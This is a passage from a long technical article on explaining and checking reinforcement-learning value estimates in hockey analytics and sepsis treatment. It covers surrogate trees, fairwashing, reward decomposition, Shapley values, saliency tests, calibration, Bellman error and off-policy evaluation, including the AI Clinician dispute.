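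Swapping two measures of time does no harm, but other swaps would change the advice. If every shot in a sample from beyond 20 metres was blocked and every closer shot got through, a tree that split on distance would create exactly the same groups as a tree that split on blocking. A coach would tell his players to get closer if he saw the first tree, and to find a clear lane if he saw the second.

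These differences don't affect someone who uses the tree only to calculate values. For hockey shots, trees built by two of Sun and colleagues' methods have correlations of 0.996 and 0.994 with the network, so their values must be close. It is unclear whether the two trees also agree on which variables matter, because the paper prints only one ranking for each sport. Sun and colleagues could test this by retraining the tree on many random samples and reporting which variables keep their place in the ranking. Averaging the trees would make the values more stable, but readers would then have hundreds of trees to read.

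### A surrogate chosen to look fair

If many surrogates match a network about equally well, a company can choose the one that makes it look best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) describe a company that fears an audit of an unfair model and shows the auditor a fairer surrogate. They wrote a program, LaundryML, to show how easy this is. It searches for short lists of rules that minimise a weighted sum of disagreement with the original model, unfairness and the number of rules. The company then picks the list it prefers.

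They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Such a surrogate can match the model closely because changing a few decisions can shrink this difference a lot. Suppose a model recommends signing 300 of 500 players from one league and 200 of 500 from another, a difference of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that changes 25 decisions in each league, recommending 275 and 225, halves the difference to 10 points but still agrees with the model on 95 per cent of the players.

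Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tried this on four sets of real data, with several kinds of original model and four measures of unfairness. In every combination, they found a simple surrogate with less than half the unfairness of the original. These are the levels that its fidelity always exceeded:

| What the original model predicts | Surrogate agrees with it in more than |
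|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 92% of cases |
| Whether a bank customer will take out a deposit | 96% |
| Whether an offender will reoffend within two years | 81% |
| Whether a credit card user will default | 90% |

The surrogates matched about as well on people the researchers hadn't tailored them to, and on other models trained for the same task. An auditor looking for a drop in fidelity would therefore probably miss the manipulation.

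An auditor with access to the original model can ignore the surrogate and compare the model's own decisions for the two groups, but a player who receives only a printed tree can't. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate could be while still matching the model closely. A wide range would mean that the company could choose how fair its surrogate looked.

The experiments concern yes-or-no decisions about groups of people, but a club in a contract dispute could use the same trick on one player. It could choose from several equally faithful trees and show him the one that puts the most weight on his weaknesses.

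### Situations outside the training data

Researchers usually measure fidelity on situations like those the surrogate learned from. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens in other situations. They trained small language models to predict the closing brackets in strings such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Then they simplified one part of each model's calculation and compared the simplified model with the original.

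With that part reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model still made the same prediction as the original nearly every time on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Another simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. In both cases, someone who studied only the simplified model would have misjudged how the original performs on new inputs.

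Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained to complete Java code. When a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one component cut agreement with the original model to 75 per cent on Java, and to as little as 61 per cent on programming languages it was not trained on.

These were small models, and the researchers simplified parts of them instead of training trees to copy them, so the figures don't carry over to hockey, though the cause might. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications kept only what mattered in the data used to make them. Adding unfamiliar data might therefore help, and action replacement does this by training the tree on shots from places where players rarely shoot. The researchers also warn that a simplification may still miss features that the model represents only weakly.

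Action replacement also covers only one kind of novelty. Sun and colleagues used a single season of hockey and left out overtime, which has substantially different rules. Neither the network nor the tree was trained on overtime, so their close match in regular play is no evidence that they would match in overtime.

### What the soccer tree implies about through balls

A through ball is a pass into the space behind the defenders for a teammate to run onto. Sun and colleagues say their soccer tree gives the "insight" that through balls are not the best way to set up a goal, because a shot right after one is usually less promising.

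The tree doesn't support such a general claim. Its first split is on whether the shot was blocked. According to Sun and colleagues' description, the tree splits on through balls only among blocked shots, and their list of variables shows that it does so only once. It therefore compares blocked shots that followed a through ball with other blocked shots.

The overall picture could easily be the opposite, as these invented values show:

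| Event before the shot | Share blocked | Value if blocked | Value if not blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through ball | 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Anything else | 40% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Shots after a through ball are better by 0.05 overall, partly because defenders block fewer of them, but among blocked shots they are worse by 0.05.

Even if the rule held for every shot, it would be hard to use as advice, because a player choosing a pass doesn't know whether the later shot will be blocked. The tree for shots also leaves out every through ball that didn't lead to a shot, such as those the goalkeeper collected. To judge through balls, an analyst would have to compare the values of the passes themselves, which the network can supply directly.

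Sun and colleagues present the rule as a finding, and a coach who trusted it might discourage a useful pass. They could say that the tree is meant as a source of ideas for people to check. That would be a reasonable use, and this idea is easy to check.

### Using a readable model from the start

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objects to surrogates in general. She argues that if an explanation always agreed with the network, people could use it instead of the network. An explanation that sometimes disagrees is wrong in those cases. She therefore advises developers to use readable models from the start.

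A club can run the network and the tree on the same shot and set the tree's explanation aside if their values are far apart. But this check doesn't reveal when the two reach similar values through different calculations.

A second reply is that developers may need the network in order to find a good readable model. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing game, against a method that learns a decision tree from practice, without a trained network to copy. After 200,000 practice games, the directly learned tree scored 104.3, while VIPER's trees reached the maximum of 200.

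Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of Rudin's point, because nobody needs the network once the tree plays perfectly. Bastani and colleagues intended VIPER's trees to replace networks, partly because a computer can check trees more easily. They measured how much the inputs could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per situation for the Pong tree. For a comparable network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and was unfinished after an hour in the fifth.

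Later work is less favourable to copying. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that copied trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well, but also that methods that grow a tree directly haven't been able to use the power of neural networks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises trees directly and reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Deproost and colleagues compared their 2026 copies only with the original network and a version of their own method, so their comparison doesn't show whether directly learned formulas would have done as well.

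All of these comparisons concern choosing actions, but a hockey club needs values. The club could still follow Rudin's advice and rate players with the tree instead of the network. The explanation of a rating would then describe the calculation that produced it. The ratings would change somewhat, and nobody knows whether they would get worse, because Sun and colleagues compared the tree with the network, not with the goals teams went on to score.

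### A readable model for low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, built a readable model from the start. It covers the choice between fluids, vasopressors, both or neither for intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

The researchers began with 15,653 intensive-care stays, described by 123 variables for each hour. They then looked only for situations where doctors disagree:

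1. A program learns which patients count as similar, by learning to predict what doctors did.
2. It keeps the moments when similar patients received different treatments. A treatment counts as an option only if at least 20 similar patients received it.
3. It sorts these moments into groups, called decision regions.
4. It estimates how patients move between regions after each treatment, and calculates the value of each option from that.

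This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. With four treatments, the table has at most 76 values, compared with 18,750 in the AI Clinician sepsis system. Doctors can review all the recommendations in one sitting. The researchers added variables in response to doctors' comments on earlier versions.

The inspection also revealed doubtful recommendations. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the model recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of these patients did badly whatever doctors gave them, so the model estimated little benefit from treatment. In two other regions, the model recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Doctors may hold back in these cases because more fluid could enter the lungs. Nobody could have found these cases by listing a neural network's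 whole policy.

Estimates from past records put all three versions ahead of current practice, but Zhang and colleagues stress that such estimates don't prove a treatment effective or even safe. They didn't train a neural network on the same task, so their study can't show whether the readable model was less accurate than a network would have been, or by how much.

The model gives up detail by recommending a type of treatment without a dose and making no recommendation outside the 19 regions. A doctor can read all 76 values in the table but still may not see why her patient belongs in one region and not another, because the similarity measure that places patients in regions uses many weighted variables.

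The researchers also reviewed the notes for 50 patients whose doctors had chosen a different treatment from the model's. The notes contained plans, such as reducing the vasopressor "as tolerated", but no reasons for particular decisions. Although the researchers could inspect the model's calculation, they could not tell from the records why the doctors had chosen differently.

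## Can the number be broken into parts that a user understands?

A doctor who asks why one treatment has a slightly higher action value than another needs an explanation of those two values, not a copy of the whole network. One kind of explanation lists the future rewards that make up each value, grouped by type or by when they arrive. Another divides each value among the inputs, such as blood pressure and age.

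### One value for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several things they care about. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping these things apart during training, so that the network outputs a separate action value for each. If c stands for a kind of reward, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

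where the sum runs over all kinds and Q_c is the expected total of future rewards of kind c alone. To compare actions a and b, a user subtracts part by part:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Take an invented sepsis system that earns 100 points if the patient survives, loses 2 for each day on a ventilator and loses 30 for lasting kidney failure, without a discount:

| Kind of reward | More fluid | More vasopressor | Difference |
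|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.76 × 100 = 76 | +4 |
| Ventilator | 6 days × −2 = −12 | 2 days × −2 = −4 | −8 |
| Kidney failure | 0.10 × −30 = −3 | 0.25 × −30 = −7.5 | +4.5 |
| Total | 65 | 64.5 | +0.5 |

Fluid offers a better chance of surviving with healthy kidneys, while the vasopressor saves four days on a ventilator. A patient may have strong views about that trade-off, but a doctor who saw only the totals would think the choice hardly mattered. The doctor can also see how much the comparison depends on the designers' weights. If each ventilator day subtracted 2.5 points instead of 2, the vasopressor would come out ahead by 1.5. This figure is approximate because a system trained with the new weights might also choose differently later in the treatment.

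Some systems have too many kinds of reward for such a table. One that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore list only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. If an action has advantages of 9, 2 and 1 and disadvantages of 5 and 1, the 9 is enough, because the disadvantages total 6. In the sepsis example, it takes both of fluid's advantages to outweigh the 8 points for the ventilator.

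Before training, the designers must choose kinds of reward that mean something to users, record each kind separately and give the network an output for each. Nobody can recover the parts later from a total of 65. The method also adds nothing to the AI Clinician, which has only one kind of reward, survival.

### Parts that assume different futures

The parts also need a common assumption about the next action. An older method updates each part as if the next action would be the best one for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid game where reaching the treasure ends the game and collecting gold doesn't. The trained player stayed on the square below the treasure, walking into a wall until the game ended.

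The separate values showed why the player kept walking into the wall. Going up would earn the treasure but end the game, so it had no value for gold. Walking into the wall kept both prizes available, so its total included the value of both, even though each required a different next move and the player never made either one.

The remedy is to find the action with the highest total in the next state, a⁺, and use it to update every part:

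new Q_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + α · [r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts then settle at the correct values, but their proof applies only to values stored in a table, not to neural networks. In the grid game, where they could calculate the correct parts exactly, their network's estimates came very close. In larger problems, errors in the parts can cancel out, so the total can be accurate even when the parts are not.

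The right next action to use in calculating the parts depends on the policy that the number assumes. The hockey network estimates how play usually continues, so its parts would have to be calculated with the action that players took next.

In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent gets small "shaping" rewards for flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning. The parts showed that near the pad, these rewards almost entirely determined whether the agent fired the main engine, while the penalty for crashing hardly counted, which even the developers hadn't expected.

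The parts also exposed a fault in a system trained by the older method. Some penalties had large positive values, though penalties can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. Nobody would have noticed the fault from the total alone, because a total can be positive or negative.

These are case studies by experts examining their own systems. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the parts as "reward bars" to people without that expertise.

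### When the rewards arrive

A user may care more about when a reward comes than about its kind. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the expected rewards are:

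| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down only because the coins come sooner, so a user who doesn't mind waiting has no reason to prefer that route.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so a network can output the expected reward for each step separately, with one last number for all later rewards. In training, each target list starts with the reward just received. The rest is the next state's list, discounted and shifted one place, with its last two numbers added together. After the drone's first move down, the next state's list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. Multiplying these numbers by 0.95 and shifting them gives the bottom row of the table.

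Towers and colleagues retrained existing networks for three Atari games in this way. The new networks scored at least as well as the old ones, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Their action values were close to the originals but not identical, so an explanation based on a new network may not be faithful to the original network. Surrogate trees have the same problem.

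One comparison in Seaquest, a submarine game, was between firing now and waiting. The choice affected only when the reward came. Firing brought it earlier, and the expected rewards after that were the same either way.

Splitting the value by when rewards arrive would also distinguish the close-range and long-range hockey shots that both had an action value of 0.5, because only the close-range shot brings any immediate reward. But the coach still wouldn't see how often the team loses the puck after each type of shot.

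### Putting the parts into words

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer questions in ordinary English about a trained controller. The controller sets two pumps that fill four connected water tanks. It loses points when the water in either of the two lower tanks is at the wrong level, or when the pump settings change abruptly.

Suppose an operator asks what the controller is trying to achieve in the long run. The answer takes four steps:

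1. A language model chooses the right tool for the question.
2. Another writes code that splits the reward into its kinds.
3. A simulator runs the controller forward and records each kind of reward at each step.
4. A language model receives the resulting chart and describes it.

In one example, the answer was that the controller first corrects the level in the second tank and then brings both tanks closer to their targets.

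The rewards in this chart come from the simulator, not from a value network, so the chart alone wouldn't show the operator that a network had overestimated an action. She could check by adding up the discounted simulated rewards and comparing the total with the network's estimate.

A separate language model checks the generated code but not the descriptions, so a description may not match its chart. Kim and colleagues tested the choice of tools on 90 questions, and the best model chose correctly 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples. They also tested whether the system could write code for alternative controllers, using ten requests in seven trials, and found that a debugging step greatly reduced the failures. They checked the descriptions by looking at examples themselves, and judged those accurate.

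In their supplement, Kim and colleagues report that correcting an error in the code for another type of chart slightly changed both the chart and its description. They say their main conclusions still held. But testing the wording alone wouldn't be enough, because a description can match its chart and still mislead the operator if the chart is wrong.

A program could check simple statements, such as which tank has the larger penalty, against the numbers in the chart. It would be harder to check the statement that the controller "sacrifices some control effort" to correct a tank, because the language model added the purpose. The chart shows only a penalty followed by an improvement.

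### Sharing the number among the inputs

*Shapley values* divide a number among the inputs that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. For a value network, the participants are the features of the state. The method starts from the network's average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected output changes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders.

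For two features, with v standing for the expected output when only the listed features are known, the first feature's share is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Suppose a network gives these values to four equally common kinds of hockey shot:

| | Extra player on the ice | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Close range | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Long range | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The average is 0.50. For the close-range shot with an extra player, revealing the distance first raises the expected value to 0.56, and revealing the extra player then raises it to 0.64. In the other order, the values are 0.54 and 0.64. Averaging each feature's increases over the two orders gives (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08 for the distance and (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.06 for the extra player. These add up to 0.14, the whole difference from the average.

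A coach could easily misread these shares. Moving this shot back to long range would lower its value by 0.20. The Shapley share is only 0.08 because it also averages over situations without the extra player.

The shares always add up to the difference from the average. Features that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. When two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Shapley proved that only his method has all four properties.

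Despite that uniqueness, the split depends on what the software assumes about a hidden feature. The earlier simple network values a shot at 0.65 − 0.005 × distance, and each shot lasts a tenth of a second per metre. If shots from 10 and 20 metres are equally common, the average value is 0.575, and the closer shot, at 0.60, is 0.025 above it. If the software uses only combinations that occur in the data, knowing the duration is as good as knowing the distance, so each gets 0.0125. If it mixes distances and durations freely, distance gets the full 0.025 and duration gets nothing.

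The second answer describes this network correctly, since the network ignores duration, but the software has to run the network on impossible shots to discover this. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mostly prefer the first approach and stress that users need to know which assumption a chart relies on.

The shares also become impossible to calculate exactly when there are many inputs. The hockey network's 390 inputs have about 10¹¹⁷ possible subsets, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

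### Explaining the action, the result or the estimate

Even an exact Shapley value can explain something other than what the user wants to know. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a player on a two-by-two grid who reaches the goal by moving north. The player loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so moving north has a value of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

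When the player is in the lower row, the row gets a Shapley value of 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 and the column gets zero. Yet the player should move north from every square, so they would still earn 8 without knowing the row. Knowing the row helps to predict the result, but it doesn't change the player's choice or the result.

Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining what the system does, what results from its actions, and what the value network predicts. They illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, both routes to the destination are equally long. The arrow on the sign explains why the car turns right, but it doesn't affect the length of the journey. The distance on the sign could help an observer predict that length, even if the car ignores it.

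At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car's expected return is 9 if it follows the arrow and 4 if it has to guess, so the arrow now gets credit for 5 points of the result.

Shapley values for a value network explain only its predictions. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so every position in their game has a value of zero. Every square therefore has a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the player must block the third. A sepsis chart could likewise make a dangerous reading look unimportant if doctors always respond to it well, much as asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records.

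### A chart for steroid doses

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a value network on the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients. The network covers ten steroid dose levels, from none to more than 400 mg, and uses 17 features for each day. The basic reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. The training method also lowers the values of doses that are rare in the records.

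They then applied SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, to the recommended doses. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, this explains what the system does rather than its action values. Sex, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and breathing rate had the most influence, and the ranking for the doctors' own doses was similar.

A clinician can use such a ranking to decide what to question, such as why a patient's sex should affect the dose so much when the network already has the patient's weight. She can't tell from the ranking whether the reason is biological or a habit of the doctors in the records. Zhang and colleagues say that SHAP doesn't show what causes patients to do better.

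The researchers take the similar rankings as a sign that the system uses information clinicians would recognise. That is reasonable, but two policies can depend equally on blood pressure and respond to it in opposite ways. In a second group of 372 patients, the system recommended steroids on the first day for 21.5 per cent, while doctors gave them to 46.5 per cent. A clinician who saw only the ranking wouldn't know about this difference.

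Their discussion also interprets the patient's earlier steroid treatment as an influence, although it isn't among the 17 features they list.

The SHAP results also don't reveal a possible problem with the values themselves. In the main group, 38.6 per cent of patients died, which would make the average basic reward about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that adds up to 0.15 a day for improvement, for at most seven days. Even if every patient earned the maximum, the average would be about 1.28, but the reported average value for the doctors' policy is 1.84. There may be a simple reason, such as a different scale, but a clinician would need to know it before interpreting the value for one patient.

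### Testing what people see in a saliency map

For networks that take images as input, researchers often use *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to the network's internal signals, and others blur or alter part of the image and measure how the output changes.

Towers and colleagues made such maps for Breakout. The ball stood out for the reward expected at the next step, and the bricks mattered more for the reward expected 40 steps ahead. The researchers explain that the ball matters immediately, while the remaining bricks determine what the player can score later. This is plausible, but the maps would look the same if the network had merely learned to respond to certain places on the screen.

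Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested a similar explanation in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Maps for Breakout often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, and people had concluded that trained systems learn to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues used an editable version of the game to move the tunnel sideways, then made new maps.

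The highlight appeared with the tunnel at some positions on the screen but not at others. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the scene. The same test would work for the story about the ball and the bricks.

### Matching the method to the question

The doctor choosing between fluid at 65 and a vasopressor at 64.5 could ask any of these questions:

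| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| What do I gain and lose by choosing fluid? | One value for each kind of reward | Separate rewards and outputs, set up before training |
| When will the benefits come? | One value for each future step | A retrained network, or a simulator |
| Why is the value for this patient below average? | Shapley values for the action value | A stated assumption about hidden features |
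| Which readings led to this recommendation? | Shapley values for the choice of action | The same |
| Which readings does the system need to get good results? | Shapley values for the result | An estimate of how patients would do if the system lacked a reading |
| Which part of a scan should I ask about? | Saliency map | A test that changes that part |

A language model can put any of these answers into words, but the doctor still needs the chart to check them.

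## How can an outsider check whether the number is right?

An explanation can be accurate even when the number it explains is wrong. In the invented sepsis example, more fluid had a value of 65, which included 80 points for an 80 per cent chance of survival. If only 70 per cent of such patients survive, the value of fluid should be 55, and the vasopressor, at 64.5, is the better choice. The doctor's chart would still correctly show how the system arrived at 65. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the system's numbers with what happened to real patients.

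### Counting goals

Such a comparison is easiest for the hockey network, whose values are probabilities for play as it usually continues. An analyst can test their *calibration*. If the values are well calibrated, teams score next about half the time when the network gives them a chance of 0.5, and likewise for other values. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on matches that it did not learn from.
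2. Sort the events into groups with similar values.
3. In each group, compare the average value with how often the team did score next.

The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Values in the group | Average value | Team scored next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.40 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 0.60–0.70 | 0.65 | 57% |

This network would be about right for poor and middling positions but too optimistic about good ones.

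Liu and Schulte's data contain almost 3,000 events per match, but a match has only a few goals, and all the events between two goals share the same next goal. The analyst should therefore use the number of stretches of play between goals, rather than the number of events, as the sample size. With 400 stretches in a group, luck alone typically shifts the result by 0.025. Detecting an error of 0.01 with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 stretches, more than a season provides.

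A network that gave every shot the league average would also pass this test, although its estimates wouldn't distinguish good shots from bad ones. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison for particular situations, such as the last five minutes or play with an extra man.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the network for steroid doses, made a similar comparison. They sorted patients into 20 groups by estimated return and found that groups with higher estimates had higher survival rates. This supports the order of the estimates but not their level, because the groups would show the same pattern if every estimate were 0.5 too high. They also took these estimates from a separate network that had learned the value of what doctors did, so the comparison doesn't test the doses their system recommends.

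### Treatments that patients did not receive

Calibration can't test the value of a shot that a player didn't take, and similar moments when somebody did shoot are a poor substitute, because players choose their shots for a reason. Doctors choose treatments for a reason too, and this can make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50 to 60 per cent among severely ill patients and from 80 to 90 per cent among milder cases. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe cases and 10 of 100 mild ones:

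| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the drug | 90, of whom 54 survive | 10, of whom 9 survive | 63 |
| 100 patients without it | 10, of whom 5 survive | 90, of whom 72 survive | 77 |

The drug helps both groups, yet fewer of the patients who received it survive. An analyst can correct for this by comparing severe cases with other severe cases, if the records show how ill each patient was. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that the problem gets harder when doctors make many decisions in a row. No statistical test can show that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, so clinicians have to judge whether they do.

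*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that systems trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The systems had almost no records of untreated patients to learn from, so they mistakenly estimated that doing nothing might be better.

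### Why a small training error proves little

A developer's report of a small training error does not establish that a value network is accurate. The usual measure is the *Bellman error*, which is the difference between the network's estimate of an action's value and the average of the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action. It can be estimated without knowing the true values, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that it can be tiny when the network's values are badly wrong.

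Let Δ be the error in a value, meaning the network's estimate minus the true value. True values satisfy the training equation exactly, so they cancel out and leave

Bellman error = Δ now − γ × average Δ at the next step

The Bellman error compares each value with the next one, so if both are too high, their errors largely cancel. The hockey network has no discount (γ = 1). If all its values for the home team were 0.05 too high, the errors would cancel completely except just before a goal or the end of the match, where there is no next value to subtract. A match with 3,000 events and six goals has seven such points, so the average Bellman error would be 0.05 × 7/3,000, or about 0.0001, although every value is off by 0.05. A calibration test on enough matches would reveal the error.

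Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

Missing data can also hide a wrong estimate. Suppose that a recorded dose brings a patient into a state where the policy would give a second dose that no doctor has given there. The true value of the second dose is 20, but the network estimates it at 90. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward in between, the network can satisfy the Bellman equation for the first dose by valuing it at 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, when the true value is 19.8. The Bellman error on the recorded dose is then zero, and the records can't show that 90 is wrong because any other number would fit them equally well.

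Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, where they could find the true values by running the simulator. They compared two training methods. One directly minimises the Bellman error. The other, *fitted Q-evaluation*, holds the next value fixed while it adjusts the current one, then updates the fixed values and repeats. These are the results for three of the five robots, using the data that differed most from the policy being evaluated:

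| Robot | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 43% | 35 | 21% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are percentages of the average true value. For Humanoid, the network with a Bellman error of 0.07 had six times the value error of the network with a Bellman error of 484.

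Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with the actual error in the value estimates among networks trained by the same method, when the data came from the policy under evaluation. Bellman error can therefore help a developer follow training, though an auditor can't use it to certify the result.

### Giving some patients more weight

To judge a treatment policy without trying it on patients, researchers use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well one policy would do from data recorded under another. A common approach, *importance weighting*, relies on patients who happened to receive what the new policy recommends and lets them stand in for the rest. Each patient's weight is

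w = product over all steps of (probability of the dose under the new policy ÷ probability of the dose under the doctors' policy)

Suppose doctors gave fluid to 80 of 100 similar patients and a vasopressor to the other 20, and 15 of those 20 survived. A new policy would give everyone the vasopressor. Each patient who received the vasopressor gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and the others get zero. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 15 × 5 ÷ 100 = 75 per cent.

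Real treatment involves many decisions, and if the new policy always gives one particular dose, a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero. If the doctor agrees with the policy half the time, the chance of agreeing ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and each patient who matches all ten times gets a weight of 1,024. Among 3,855 patients, about four would match. If six happened to match and all survived, the estimated survival rate would be 6 × 1,024 ÷ 3,855, or 159 per cent.

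Weighted importance sampling prevents such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It introduces some bias and still depends on the same few patients.

Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2018 study. They trained a system much like the AI Clinician, with 750 patient groups and 25 treatments, and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, having stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

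### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues reported low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's. Using weighted importance sampling, they also found that the system's treatments had a reliably higher value than the doctors'.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), showed how both kinds of evidence can mislead. On one of the weighted estimates, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than all the others, including the doctors'. Only patients who had received neither drug counted towards that policy's score, and they were less ill to begin with.

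The researchers also plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and the recommended dose. Mortality was lowest where the two matched, which seemed to support their system. But they got similar curves for a policy of never treating anyone and for one that chose doses at random. Sicker patients receive much larger doses, and most of the dose levels a policy can recommend are tiny by comparison. The difference from the recommended dose therefore mostly reflects how much the patient received, and so how ill they were. Their system was not the AI Clinician, but the result shows that low mortality at matching doses is weak evidence for any such system.

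Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug score comes only from the healthiest patients, but argued that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's own score, because their system gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

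The reply answers part of the criticism. The patients who matched the AI Clinician can't simply have been those who needed no drugs, but they may have been unusual in some other way, as the matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test were. The developers also still rely on a method that, by their own account, can give a high score to a bad policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which describes another sepsis system, gives the same example and leaves out this kind of evaluation.

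As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues report in their reply that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended dose. This shows the system mostly avoids treatments that doctors never use. But if 5 per cent of patients receive the recommended dose at each step, only 1 in 400 will receive it two steps in a row.

They also simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment using the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average length of treatment was also close. This is a good overall check of the probabilities for what doctors usually do, but it doesn't test what would happen if they followed the AI Clinician.

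The developers say that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, and that it needs testing on patients as they are treated. So the dispute is mainly about how much the old records can show before such a trial. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that these methods are most reliable for refining existing practice, because more patients in the records will then have been treated as the new policy recommends.

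The readable model for low blood pressure, which advises only where doctors disagree, supports this conclusion. Effective sample size measures how much of the data an estimate uses. Zhang and colleagues report effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 for the model's three versions, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same database reached a few hundred at most.

### A check with a calculator

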